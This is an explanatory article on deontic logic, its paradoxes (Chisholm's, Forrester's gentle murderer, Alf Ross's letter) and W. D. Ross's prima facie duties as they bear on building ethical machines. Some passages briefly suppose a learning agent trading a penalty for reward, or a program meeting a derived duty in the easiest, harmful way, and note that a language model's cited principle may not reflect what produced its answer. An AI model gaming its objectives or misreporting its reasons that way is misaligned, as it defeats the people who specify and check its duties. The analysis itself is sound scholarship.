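# Deontic logic and prima facie duty systems in machine ethics

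## Obligation in logic and the aims of machine ethics

Deontic logic is the branch of logic concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians use it to work out what follows from a claim about duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), if you must return your friend's car by noon, then it is impermissible not to. Machine ethics is a younger field, in which computer scientists and philosophers try to build machines that treat people in ethically acceptable ways. The two fields came together in the early 2000s. In *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) combined logics of obligation, knowledge and action into a model of moral argument about information technology and indicated how software might run it. Other researchers turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross and his prima facie duties,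 which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them in the case at hand. Michael and Susan Anderson wrote programs that learn from examples how to weigh these duties.

In projects of this kind, a person can read the duties that the machine uses. Most prominent AI systems today instead learn their behaviour through training, and nobody can point to a line in them that states a given duty.

### Agents that behave well and agents that reason about ethics

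Machine ethics has produced few working systems relative to the amount of argument about it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 machines, found by searching eight library databases and following up related work. According to the survey, many researchers want to prevent harm as machines gain autonomy, while others hope that programming an ethical theory will clarify what it implies. Some hold that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about what is right. The usual reply is that leaving the machine idle is also a choice with moral consequences.

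The field's vocabulary for its goal comes from the philosopher James Moor. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguishes four kinds of agent. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions do good or harm, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. Moor's example is the cash machine, which checks the balance, pays out the right sum and often caps the daily withdrawal. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies what is ethically relevant in a situation, applies general principles and resolves conflicts between them. *Full ethical agents*, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor advised the field to aim for explicit agents, because full ones were too high a target,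 at least for the time being, and implicit ones too low.

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots consult three laws before they act. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. These laws already contain exceptions and a ranking of rules, both of which later researchers had to formalise. They also have unintended consequences. Moor pointed out that a robot that took the first law literally might have to leave its owner and travel the world preventing harm, or obstruct any of its owner's plans that carried some risk.

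Moor granted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree, and he asked only that an explicit agent have general principles or "at least act as if it had" them. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe explicit agents more strictly, as machines whose normative premises can be found directly in their programming or reasoning process. The choice between these descriptions made little difference in 2007, when Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic. It matters now because a trained system that talks fluently about duties could meet Moor's description but not the stricter one. The stricter description is more useful because someone who can find a premise can also correct it.

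### Rules written in advance and behaviour learned from data

How a machine acquires its ethics is a separate question from whether it is an implicit or explicit ethical agent. In a top-down approach, people write down what they already know about right conduct and the machine applies it, typically by logical or case-based reasoning. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from labelled examples or from trial and error. A cash machine's withdrawal limit is a rule written in advance, but the machine is only an implicit agent. Moor allowed that an explicit agent might acquire its ethical knowledge by training a neural network, but guessed two years later, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, that conventional programming was perhaps the best way.

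Tolmeijer and colleagues describe characteristic weaknesses in each approach. Written rules make behaviour predictable, but people rarely state their moral knowledge in enough detail for concrete cases, so the programmer has to interpret it and may get it wrong. A strict rule also grows very long, because every exception needs an amendment. When rules conflict, it is hard to decide which should give way. A learning system avoids the work of writing rules but needs consistently labelled data. It may learn the wrong rule from that data, or fail on cases unlike any it has seen. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches, so their designers must decide which part does what.

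### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary propositional logic. O(A) means that A is obligatory, P(A) that A is permitted and F(A) that A is forbidden, where A stands for a statement such as "you return the car". Any one of these operators, combined with ¬ ("not"), is enough to define the other two.

| Status of A | In terms of O | In terms of P | In terms of F |
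|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O(A) | ¬P(¬A) | F(¬A) |
| Forbidden | O(¬A) | ¬P(A) | F(A) |
| Permitted | ¬O(¬A) | P(A) | ¬F(A) |
| Omissible (not obligatory) | ¬O(A) | P(¬A) | ¬F(¬A) |

Most authors define the other concepts from O. A prohibition is then an obligation not to do something, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition. This is called *weak permission*. A *strong permission*, where a rule expressly allows an action as an exception to a prohibition, requires formal tools that the table doesn't include.

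Logicians traditionally draw the four statuses as a square. "Obligatory" and "forbidden" are the upper corners, with "permitted" below "obligatory" and "omissible" below "forbidden". The upper two cannot both be true of the same A, and the lower two cannot both be false. Each upper status implies the one below it, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Statuses on a diagonal contradict each other, so A is either forbidden or permitted, but not both. When both lower statuses hold, A is *optional*, such as buying your friend dinner.

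The square rests on a substantial assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that, given the definitions and the freedom to swap logically equivalent statements inside O, the square is equivalent to the principle that A and ¬A are never both obligatory. Anyone who thinks that real duties can conflict therefore has to reject part of the square.

### Standard deontic logic

Islamic thinkers had noticed the parallel between "obligatory" and "necessary" by the tenth century. Georg Henrik von Wright turned it into a modern discipline in 1951, and *standard deontic logic* grew out of his work. Its central idea is the ideal world. As McNamara and Prakken explain in *Introduction*, every possible world w has a non-empty set of ideal alternatives, worlds where things go as they should by the norms of w. O(A) is true in w when A is true in all of w's ideal alternatives, P(A) when A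 is true in at least one of them, and F(A) when A is true in none.

The system contains all of propositional logic, including the rule that from A and "if A then B" one may infer B. To this it adds two axioms and a rule, where → stands for "if … then":

- **K (distribution):** O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B)). If it is obligatory that A brings B with it, and A is obligatory, then so is B.
- **D (consistency):** O(A) → ¬O(¬A). Obligations do not conflict.
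- **Necessitation:** if A is a theorem, so is O(A).

We can check each of them against the ideal worlds. For K, suppose A → B and A both hold in every ideal world; then B must too. For D, suppose A and ¬A were both obligatory. Both would hold in every ideal world, and since there is at least one such world, it would contain a contradiction. Necessitation is sound because a theorem is true in all worlds, including the ideal ones.

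K and necessitation together imply that obligation is *closed under logical consequence*, meaning that if A → B is a theorem, then so is O(A) → O(B). An agent obliged to do something is also obliged to do everything it logically entails.

To apply the rule to the borrowed car, let r stand for "you return the car", n for "you return it by noon" and ∧ for "and".

1. O(r ∧ n). This is the duty we start from.
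2. (r ∧ n) → r. This is a truth of propositional logic.
3. O((r ∧ n) → r), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. O(r ∧ n) → O(r), from line 3 by K.
5. O(r), from lines 1 and 4. You ought to return the car.
6. ¬O(¬r), from line 5 by D. By the definition of P, this is P(r): you may return it.

Line 5 also gives F(¬r), so keeping the car is forbidden. People can see this without a logic, but a program needs one, or something equivalent, to derive the duties that follow from those someone has written down. The same steps, applied to other everyday duties, lead to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts, the so-called paradoxes of deontic logic. Even in this example, what you owe your friend once noon has passed is a hard case.

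Each of the three principles is open to dispute. Von Wright rejected necessitation because it makes every tautology obligatory, including "you return the car or you do not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that rule mostly as a technical convenience. D is more consequential because it rules out the moral dilemmas that many philosophers take to be real.

The system deliberately excludes O(A) → A as a theorem. Whatever is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may not happen. This difference between what ought to happen and what does happen first drew computer scientists to deontic logic. McNamara and Prakken describe its use for library databases, since borrowers should return books within three weeks but sometimes do not. A database that treated the three-week limit as a hard constraint could not store an overdue loan. If the limit is treated as an obligation, the database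 can record both the rule and the breach, and its designers can specify what should happen next.

### Systems that learn

A *reinforcement-learning agent* learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, and chooses an *action*. Its environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. In the video game Pac-Man, a common test bed for this work, the state includes the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining pellets, the actions are moves in four directions, and the reward can be the points scored. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Many algorithms do this by estimating *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It is the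 average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once trained, such an agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. A designer can attach a penalty to an unwanted action, but the penalty is added to the other rewards, which can outweigh it. For example, if eating a ghost loses the agent 100 points but soon lets it gain 200, a well-trained agent will eat the ghost.

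A *language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict a huge body of existing text. They then train it on examples of good answers and often by reinforcement learning, with rewards from human ratings or automatic checks. In reinforcement learning, the network is itself a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Users and developers can also write rules into the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it answers. Although the writer states such a rule explicitly, the model processes it as more text that shifts the probabilities,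 and the answer need not follow from it in the way that line 5 follows from lines 1 and 4. A language-model agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

### What written duties might add

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) argued for explicit norms in reinforcement learning by listing the shortcomings of rewards. An agent trained with ethical rewards and penalties often has only limited guarantees that it will behave as intended. Learned policies do not easily capture norms that conflict, have exceptions, or apply only after another norm has been violated. Changing a norm requires retraining the policy from scratch, and the finished policy does not show why an action complies.

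Only part of this list applies to language models. An operator can change a model's written instructions in a minute without retraining it, and the model will explain its answers at length on request. Moor thought a machine's justifications would be the best evidence of its ethical competence, but he wrote before machines could produce persuasive ones so easily, and nothing in a language model's training ensures that the principle it cites is what produced its answer. The complaint about guarantees also still applies.

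Explicit duties also have a limitation. A theorem prover can derive O(r) from O(r ∧ n) without error, but it cannot determine whether a car left two streets away with a flat battery counts as returned. That judgement has to come from elsewhere, and a system trained on a great deal of human text may well make it better than any list of definitions could. Moor thought the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to his whole project, and language models have partly answered it. This raises the question of what explicit duties add to a system that has already learned how to behave, and how much of that remains when the system must also decide which duties apply to the facts.

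## Paradoxes and duties that follow a violation

Standard deontic logic works for the borrowed car example as long as you can still return the car by noon. Suppose it is now one o'clock and you still have the car. You have broken your duty, but you plainly ought to do something, such as phone your friend and bring the car back late. An obligation that comes into force when another is violated is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, and standard deontic logic cannot express one satisfactorily. It also has trouble with simpler sentences, including some that contain nothing more complicated than "or".

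### Obligations and permissions with "or"

In 1941, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, the British philosopher of prima facie duties) published a puzzle about a letter. Let m stand for "you post the letter", b for "you burn it" and ∨ for "or".

1. O(m). You ought to post the letter.
2. m → (m ∨ b). This is a truth of propositional logic.
3. O(m ∨ b), from lines 1 and 2, because obligation is closed under logical consequence.

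If you ought to post a letter, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it, and you can fulfil that second obligation by burning it. One can defend the logic, since burning the letter still violates the original duty to post it, and an agent that checks all its duties will post it. But a program that took the second obligation from a list of derived goals and looked for the easiest way to satisfy it might well burn the letter.

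A second puzzle concerns permission. If a host tells you that you may sleep on the sofa bed or in the guest room, you will assume that you can choose. Standard deontic logic does not support this inference, because P(s ∨ g) is true when at least one ideal world has you in one of the two beds, and it could be the same bed in all of them. The obvious remedy is to add a principle of *free choice*, which lets us infer both P(A) and P(B) from P(A ∨ B). But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with this principle, everything is permitted if anything is. If A is permitted, it is true in some ideal world. A ∨ B is then true in that world for any B, so P(A ∨ B) is true and the new principle yields P(B). Nothing can then be obligatory, because an obligation to do A rules out permission for ¬A. Some philosophers conclude that "permitted" has two senses.

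### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones, whose neighbours need his help. Four sentences are true of him:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

This situation is ordinary. People let their neighbours down, and announcing help that never arrives makes matters worse. The sentences in a formal version should therefore be consistent and independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others.

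Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation fails the first condition:

1. O(g)
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O(¬t)
4. ¬g
5. O(t), from lines 1 and 2 by K.
6. O(¬t), from lines 3 and 4.
7. ¬O(¬t), from line 5 by D. This contradicts line 6.

Sentences 2 and 3 are both conditional, but this translation puts O outside the conditional in one and inside it in the other. Putting O in the same position in both, or swapping the two positions, gives three more translations, and each fails the second condition.

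| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | The four sentences contradict each other |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O(t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

The reason is that, in propositional logic, A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. If Jones does not go, g → O(t) and g → O(¬t) are therefore both true, whatever his duties are. Similarly, O(g) means that Jones goes in all the ideal worlds. He never stays at home in them, so ¬g → ¬t and ¬g → t are both true in all of them. We could derive in the same way that it ought to be that if Jones stays at home, he burns his neighbours' house down, so formulas like these give no guidance to an agent that has already failed in its duty.

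Another quick solution is to give up D, the axiom that rules out conflicting obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives two good reasons against this. First, Jones does not seem to be in a dilemma, so a logic that puts him in one misrepresents the story. Second, even without D, standard deontic logic derives O(t ∧ ¬t) from O(t) and O(¬t), and since a contradiction implies every statement, a single dilemma would make everything obligatory.

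According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chisholm's argument has persuaded nearly all deontic logicians that no combination of a one-place operator O and the ordinary arrow can represent sentence 3. They still disagree about how to represent it instead.

### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published a shorter and harder puzzle in 1984. Its premises are that Smith ought not to kill his mother, that if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently, and that he does kill her. Let k stand for "Smith kills his mother" and e for "Smith kills his mother gently".

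1. O(¬k)
2. k → O(e)
3. k
4. O(e), from lines 2 and 3.
5. e → k. Nobody can kill gently without killing.
6. O(k), from lines 4 and 5, because obligation is closed under logical consequence.
7. ¬O(k), from line 1 by D. This contradicts line 6.

According to line 6, Smith ought to kill his mother because he is going to kill her, which is grotesque even without the contradiction. The puzzle needs only one conditional obligation and relies on the same closure principle as Alf Ross's letter example. Some logicians respond by giving up closure. Others, inspired by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, say that line 2 mistranslates the English because the obligation covers only how the act is done. On their reading, if Smith kills his mother, the killing ought to be gentle, but it does not follow that there ought to be a killing.

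Forrester's case is a useful test because several solutions to Chisholm's puzzle do not help with it, as McNamara and Prakken note. Researchers have built a version of Forrester's case into Pac-Man.

### Two kinds of detachment

Chisholm's contradiction came from two inferences, one in line 5 and one in line 6. To compare them it helps to have a neutral notation for conditional duties. Let O(B | A) mean "B is obligatory given A", without deciding yet how the condition works. A logic with this two-place operator is a *dyadic deontic logic*. *Detachment* is the step from such a conditional duty to an unconditional one, and it comes in two forms:

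- *Factual detachment:* from A and O(B | A), infer O(B).
- *Deontic detachment:* from O(A) and O(B | A), infer O(B).

Chisholm's sentences become O(g), O(t | g), O(¬t | ¬g) and ¬g. Deontic detachment yields O(t) from the first two, and factual detachment yields O(¬t) from the last two. The new notation therefore doesn't resolve the paradox by itself, and any logic that keeps D has to restrict at least one of the two forms of detachment.

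There are arguments for both forms of detachment. J. van Eck pointed out in 1982 that we cannot take a conditional obligation seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one. If a contract requires a refund for late delivery and the parcel arrives late, the firm owes a refund, and we need factual detachment to draw that conclusion. An argument for deontic detachment is that people do not escape a duty by being about to break it. If Jones must go, and must phone if he goes, then his plan to stay at home does not excuse him from going or from phoning.

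Deontic detachment describes what Jones would do if he were behaving properly. If he follows it by telling his neighbours he is coming, but stays at home anyway, they will wait for him in vain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* uses the gentle murder example to show that factual detachment has the opposite fault. Smith can still refrain from killing, so it is hard to accept that he acquires a duty to do something as horrible as killing gently simply because he is going to kill.

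Logicians have therefore tended to favor one form or the other. Kjos-Hanssen (2016), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, describes a third school, which defends *strengthening the antecedent*: if B is obligatory given A, it remains obligatory given A and anything else. That principle is also hard to maintain, as McNamara and Prakken's example shows: you should let someone use your salt shaker if they ask, but not if they ask and you know that it contains poison.

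### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it cannot distinguish a bad outcome from a worse one. In 1969 the logician Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds instead. On his account, B is obligatory given A, written O(B | A), when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. An unconditional obligation, O(B), is the special case where A is a logical truth, so B must hold in the best worlds overall. Lennart Åqvist later developed such logics as formal systems.

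The following ranking makes all of Chisholm's duties come out true.

| Rank | Jones goes | Jones tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | No |
| Third | Yes | No |
| Worst | No | Yes |

Jones goes in the best world, so O(g) is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so O(t | g) is true. In the better of the two worlds where he stays at home, he does not tell them, so O(¬t | ¬g) is true. The ranking does not determine what Jones does, so the actual world can be the second or the fourth. The sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others.

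The gentle murder paradox is also resolved. We rank the worlds without a killing first, those with a gentle killing next and those with a brutal one last. This ranking makes O(¬k) and O(e | k) both true. O(k | k), which says that given a killing there ought to be a killing, also holds, but only trivially, because it concerns only the worlds where Smith kills. O(k) does not follow from it.

These results depend on giving up factual detachment. Deontic detachment is still valid, because if A holds in all the best worlds, then the best A-worlds are the best worlds overall, and whatever holds in all the best A-worlds holds in all the best worlds. The logic therefore still derives O(t). Jones has no intention of leaving home, yet he has an unconditional duty to tell the neighbours that he is on his way. The better advice, O(¬t | ¬g), also holds, but without factual detachment it doesn't yield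 the unconditional duty O(¬t). A program that looked up Jones's unconditional duties and carried out only the easy one would call the neighbours and produce the worst world in the table.

The usual answer is a restricted form of factual detachment, which applies only when the condition is *settled*, meaning that nobody can still change it. Once the last train has gone, Jones cannot go, and the duty to keep quiet becomes unconditional. To avoid deriving O(t) as well, the logic must now rank only the worlds still open to him. But he stays at home in all of these worlds, so the logic no longer implies that he ought to have gone and no longer registers the violation. Someone must also supply the ranking, and a situation described by twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible worlds.

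Even so, dyadic deontic logic has been among the most popular repairs to standard deontic logic, and software can reason with it. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes courses that use Chisholm's puzzle to move students from standard to dyadic deontic logic. The students work with many logics in one proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. They can use one command to search for a proof of a conjecture and another to search for a counterexample.

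### Duties that change over time

Another repair, building on the idea of a settled fact, is to record when each obligation holds. The Internet Encyclopedia gives an example in which you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. On Saturday you ought to apologise if you broke the promise, and ought not to if you kept it.

Suppose you are going to break your promise to meet a friend on Friday. On Monday you can still keep it, and you ought to, so by deontic detachment you also ought not to apologise on Saturday. By the end of Friday you can no longer keep the promise. The condition of the duty to apologise is now settled, so by factual detachment you ought to apologise. The two conclusions would contradict each other if they held at once, but the first holds on Monday and the second only after you have broken the promise.

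This repair may be all that a designer needs for many machines. A robot that knocks over a glass and must then fetch a cloth has one duty before the accident and another after it. The repair fails when both duties concern the same moment, or when the second comes due before the first. Chisholm's own example is probably of this sort, because in 1963 Jones would have had to phone before setting out, while he could still go. If he has merely decided not to go, it is not yet settled that he won't, so under the logic he still ought to say he is coming.

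Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot found an example in which time plays no part. The rules for a holiday cottage say that there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. Because this is a present fact, it counts as settled, so factual detachment yields a duty to have a sign, while deontic detachment yields a duty not to have one. The Internet Encyclopedia proves that these sentences are inconsistent in many of the systems that solve the case of the promise. The gentle murder is hard to solve for a similar reason, since Smith can only be gentle while he is killing his mother, not afterwards.

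### Other conditionals and other kinds of "ought"

Other repairs replace the ordinary arrow with another connective. One candidate is the *counterfactual conditional*, "if A were the case, B would be the case", which is not automatically true when A is false. The duty to apologise then becomes "if you were to break your promise, it would be obligatory to apologise". This keeps a single kind of obligation and needs no special two-place operator. It makes the sentences consistent and independent, provided we also put "obligatory" inside the conditional in the second sentence. If we leave "it ought to be that" at the front, as in Chisholm's wording, the contradiction returns.

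The counterfactual reading allows unrestricted factual detachment. If you are going to break a promise, it implies on Monday that you ought to apologise on Saturday, even though you could still easily keep the promise. It also doesn't resolve Smith's case, because line 4 of Forrester's derivation still follows. And it produces the pragmatic oddity, a duty to keep your promise and also apologise for breaking it.

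José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguished two kinds of "ought". In their logic, an *ideal* obligation depends on what is fixed regardless of what anyone decides, while an *actual* obligation depends on what is fixed given what the people concerned have decided. If you have decided to break your promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. These obligations do not contradict each other because they use different operators. The logic also handles the dog-and-sign example and avoids the pragmatic oddity. Kjos-Hanssen reported a conflict between some of its conditions in 2017, and Carmo and Jones published a revision in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) continues work on such logics.

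The Internet Encyclopedia raises the more basic objection that an agent needs to know which of the two obligations should guide its action. If the actual obligation should, an agent can escape a duty by deciding not to fulfil it, even though it could still change its mind. A machine built on this logic would need a safeguard against escaping its duties this way.

In 1988, the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer applied obligation to actions instead of statements. In his *dynamic deontic logic*, an action is forbidden when performing it leads to a state of violation. This suits programmers, who are used to describing what holds after each step. But the basic language cannot express that Jones does not go. And if one adds the plausible axiom that nobody is obliged both to do something and not to do it, one can prove that no possible action is forbidden. The approach also requires an agent for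 every duty. If a car's doors are open, a warning light ought to come on, but it is at least debatable whether the car has an obligation to turn it on.

### What an agent needs after a violation

Nobody has found a repair that handles all these cases without drawbacks. A designer cannot avoid the problem by instructing a machine never to break a rule, because sensors fail, other agents get in the way and people give orders that cannot all be obeyed. Laws include duties that apply after a violation. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. McNamara and Prakken describe a similar practice in fault-tolerant computing, where designers accept that a system will sometimes deviate from its specification and use deontic logic to state the corrective action.

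The literal translation of Chisholm's sentences is contradictory. Since a contradiction implies everything, a theorem prover working from that translation would confirm any duty it was asked to check. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, treat reasoning about violations as essential for systems of autonomous agents, which have to decide whether to follow a norm or break it. They call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, because the field no longer treats that logic as a standard.

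Much of the work aimed at machines relies on rules that hold by default. In the philosopher Daniel Bonevac's version, "if A, then B" means that B holds whenever A does and things are normal, and factual detachment takes precedence over deontic detachment. If you have broken your promise, the logic derives a duty to apologise and never derives a duty not to apologise. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies default rules to a manager who ought to review a budget, and requires the resulting obligations to be consistent with the facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) argues that people handle such cases easily, so a formal solution should be simple too. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and represents norms as constraints that other considerations can pre-empt.

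Kjos-Hanssen observes that a duty may go unfulfilled because it held only other things being equal, or because someone violated it. Default rules are easy to compute with, but they can blur this distinction. For example, a hospital robot may have a duty to keep a corridor clear. If it stops there to let a stretcher pass, a weightier duty has overridden the first and the robot has nothing to put right, but if it stops because it misread its map, it ought to move and report the fault. A logic that withdraws the duty in both cases does not distinguish them. Later systems therefore represent the duty and its fallback together, as a chain of compensations.

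## Conflicting duties and Ross's prima facie duties

W. D. Ross built his moral theory around cases like the hospital robot's, in which one duty gives way to a weightier one. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, by breaking the appointment. He was sure he would be justified in breaking it and wanted to explain why.

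Ross thought that two simpler theories misdescribe this choice. Immanuel Kant held that duties such as keeping promises allow no exception for helping people in distress, so you should meet your friend. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so you should help if that does more good. Ross held instead that you have a duty to keep your promise and another to relieve distress, and that the duty to relieve distress is weightier in these circumstances.

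### Prima facie duties and duties proper

An act is a *prima facie duty* if it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it your duty if the act were not also of some other morally significant kind. Your *duty proper* depends on everything that is morally significant about the act. Ross compared this to the way forces such as gravity act on a body. Each force tends to move the body in some direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces. He apologised for the Latin phrase, which may suggest a duty that only seems to bind at first sight. He meant that a promise really does count, even when you are right to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this notion the most innovative element of his theory.

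Ross listed seven kinds of duty. The examples here add some details to the accident.

| Duty | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise you have made, openly or by implication | You said you would meet your friend |
| Reparation | A wrong you have done | You caused the crash |
| Gratitude | A service someone has done you | The injured driver once lent you money |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve | The guilty driver is about to collect the innocent one's compensation |
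| Beneficence | Other people whose condition you can improve | You can stop the bleeding |
| Self-improvement | Your own character or understanding, which you can improve | You could learn first aid |
| Non-maleficence | The harm you could do to others | Moving the driver could injure his spine |

Ross did not claim that this list was complete. He thought that justice, beneficence and self-improvement all fall under the principle that we should produce as much good as possible. But we owe fidelity, reparation and gratitude to particular people because of something that has already happened.

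To show that Moore's theory leaves this out, Ross supposed that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for someone you have promised nothing. Moore's theory requires you to break the promise, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify that. A utilitarian can reply that broken promises also weaken trust, which changes the totals. Ross answered that you can imagine a case where breaking the promise still produces slightly more good after the loss of trust is counted, and the theory would again require you to break it. He also described two men dying alone together. A broken promise between them could not affect anyone else's trust, but it would still matter.

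### How Ross thought we decide

According to Ross, we know the general principles of duty as surely as the axioms of mathematics, but we are never certain of our duty in a particular case. Every act has effects we cannot foresee. Even if we knew exactly how much an act would help some people and harm others, no principle would let us deduce that it was right on the whole. He compared this to judging a poem, since nobody works out its beauty by reasoning from its separate merits and faults.

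Ross held that an act is right if it has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness among the acts open to the agent. But he saw no general rules for comparing the duties and offered only rough guidance. He thought that keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services carry a great deal of weight, and that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. Beyond that, he quoted Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception". He thought we should study the situation as fully as we can, and that we may still be wrong.

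An obvious objection to Ross's theory is that it gives us no principle for settling conflicts between duties. Ross replied that Moore's theory has the same gap, because someone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can only rely on an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair answer to Moore, but it doesn't help a programmer, who has to supply some procedure for deciding.

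Ross also thought that after breaking the promise you will feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and ought to make it up to your friend somehow. Unlike the robot in the corridor, you have something to put right. This duty resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, except that you have not violated any duty proper. It also does not quite fit Ross's own duty of reparation, which rests on a wrongful act, because stopping to help was not wrong. A program that deletes an overridden duty can no longer derive the need to apologize.

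### What a conflict does in logic

Let k stand for "you keep the appointment" and h for "you help at the accident". If O covers only duties proper, standard deontic logic can describe the case. O(h) is true, O(k) is false, and the axiom D, which says that obligations do not conflict, still holds. But the formulas contain no trace of the promise. If O also covers prima facie duties, then O(k) and O(h) are both true, and the trouble begins:

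1. O(k). You promised.
2. O(h). People need your help.
3. h → ¬k. You cannot be in both places. We treat this as a fixed truth, on a par with a theorem.
4. O(¬k), from lines 2 and 3, because obligation is closed under logical consequence.
5. ¬O(¬k), from line 1 by D. This contradicts line 4.

Giving up D removes line 5, but a single conflict then makes everything obligatory, as it did for Jones. With r for "you rob a bank", the derivation continues:

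5. O(k ∧ ¬k), by joining lines 1 and 4.
6. (k ∧ ¬k) → r. A contradiction implies everything.
7. O(r), from lines 5 and 6.

Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, trace it to three principles. *Aggregation* lets us infer O(A ∧ B) from O(A) and O(B). *Inheritance* is another name for closure under logical consequence. The third is the classical principle in line 6. Any logic with all three unrestricted explodes when duties conflict. Some logicians therefore use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but many prefer to keep classical logic and restrict aggregation or inheritance.

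### Keeping a conflict from spreading

We could give up aggregation altogether, but we sometimes need it. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, you ought to honour your father or your mother, and you ought not to honour your mother. It should follow that you ought to honour your father. With f for "you honour your father" and m for "you honour your mother", the derivation is:

1. O(f ∨ m)
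2. O(¬m)
3. O(f ∧ ¬m), by joining lines 1 and 2.
4. O(f), by inheritance.

In 1973 van Fraassen considered a restricted rule that joins two obligations only if they are consistent with each other. The rule allows line 3 here and blocks O(k ∧ ¬k) in the accident case. Unfortunately, explosion returns by a slightly longer route, as van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, show:

1. O(k)
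2. O(¬k)
3. O(r ∨ k), from line 1 by inheritance.
4. O(r ∧ ¬k), by joining lines 2 and 3, which are consistent with each other.
5. O(r), by inheritance.

The same steps work for any r that is consistent with ¬k, and symmetrical steps cover the other consistent statements. The steps from line 3 onwards also have the same form as the argument about honouring your father, so a logic cannot block the bad argument on the basis of those steps alone. Van Fraassen suspected a problem like this. He thought that ordinary deontic reasoning was sound in simple cases, but asked, "can we state precisely when we find ourselves in such a simple case?"

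Van der Torre and Tan solve the problem by controlling the order of the steps. They use two operators, O₁ for the duties we start from and O₂ for our conclusions. In the first phase, we may join consistent O₁ duties but may not apply inheritance. We can turn any O₁(A) into O₂(A), but not the other way round. In the second phase, we may apply inheritance but may no longer join duties. The argument about your father still works, because we join the duties before weakening the result. The argument for robbing a bank fails, because we would have to weaken O(k) to O(r ∨ k) before joining it with O(¬k).

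The same restriction deals with Chisholm's puzzle. One route to contradiction starts from Jones's duty both to go and to tell his neighbours, weakens it to a duty to tell them, and then applies the weaker duty to the case where he stays at home. Van der Torre and Tan forbid that last step once the duty has been weakened. Their solution requires two obligation operators, whereas ordinary speech has one "ought". Strasser and colleagues call this intuitively rather strange and note that van der Torre and Tan admit this.

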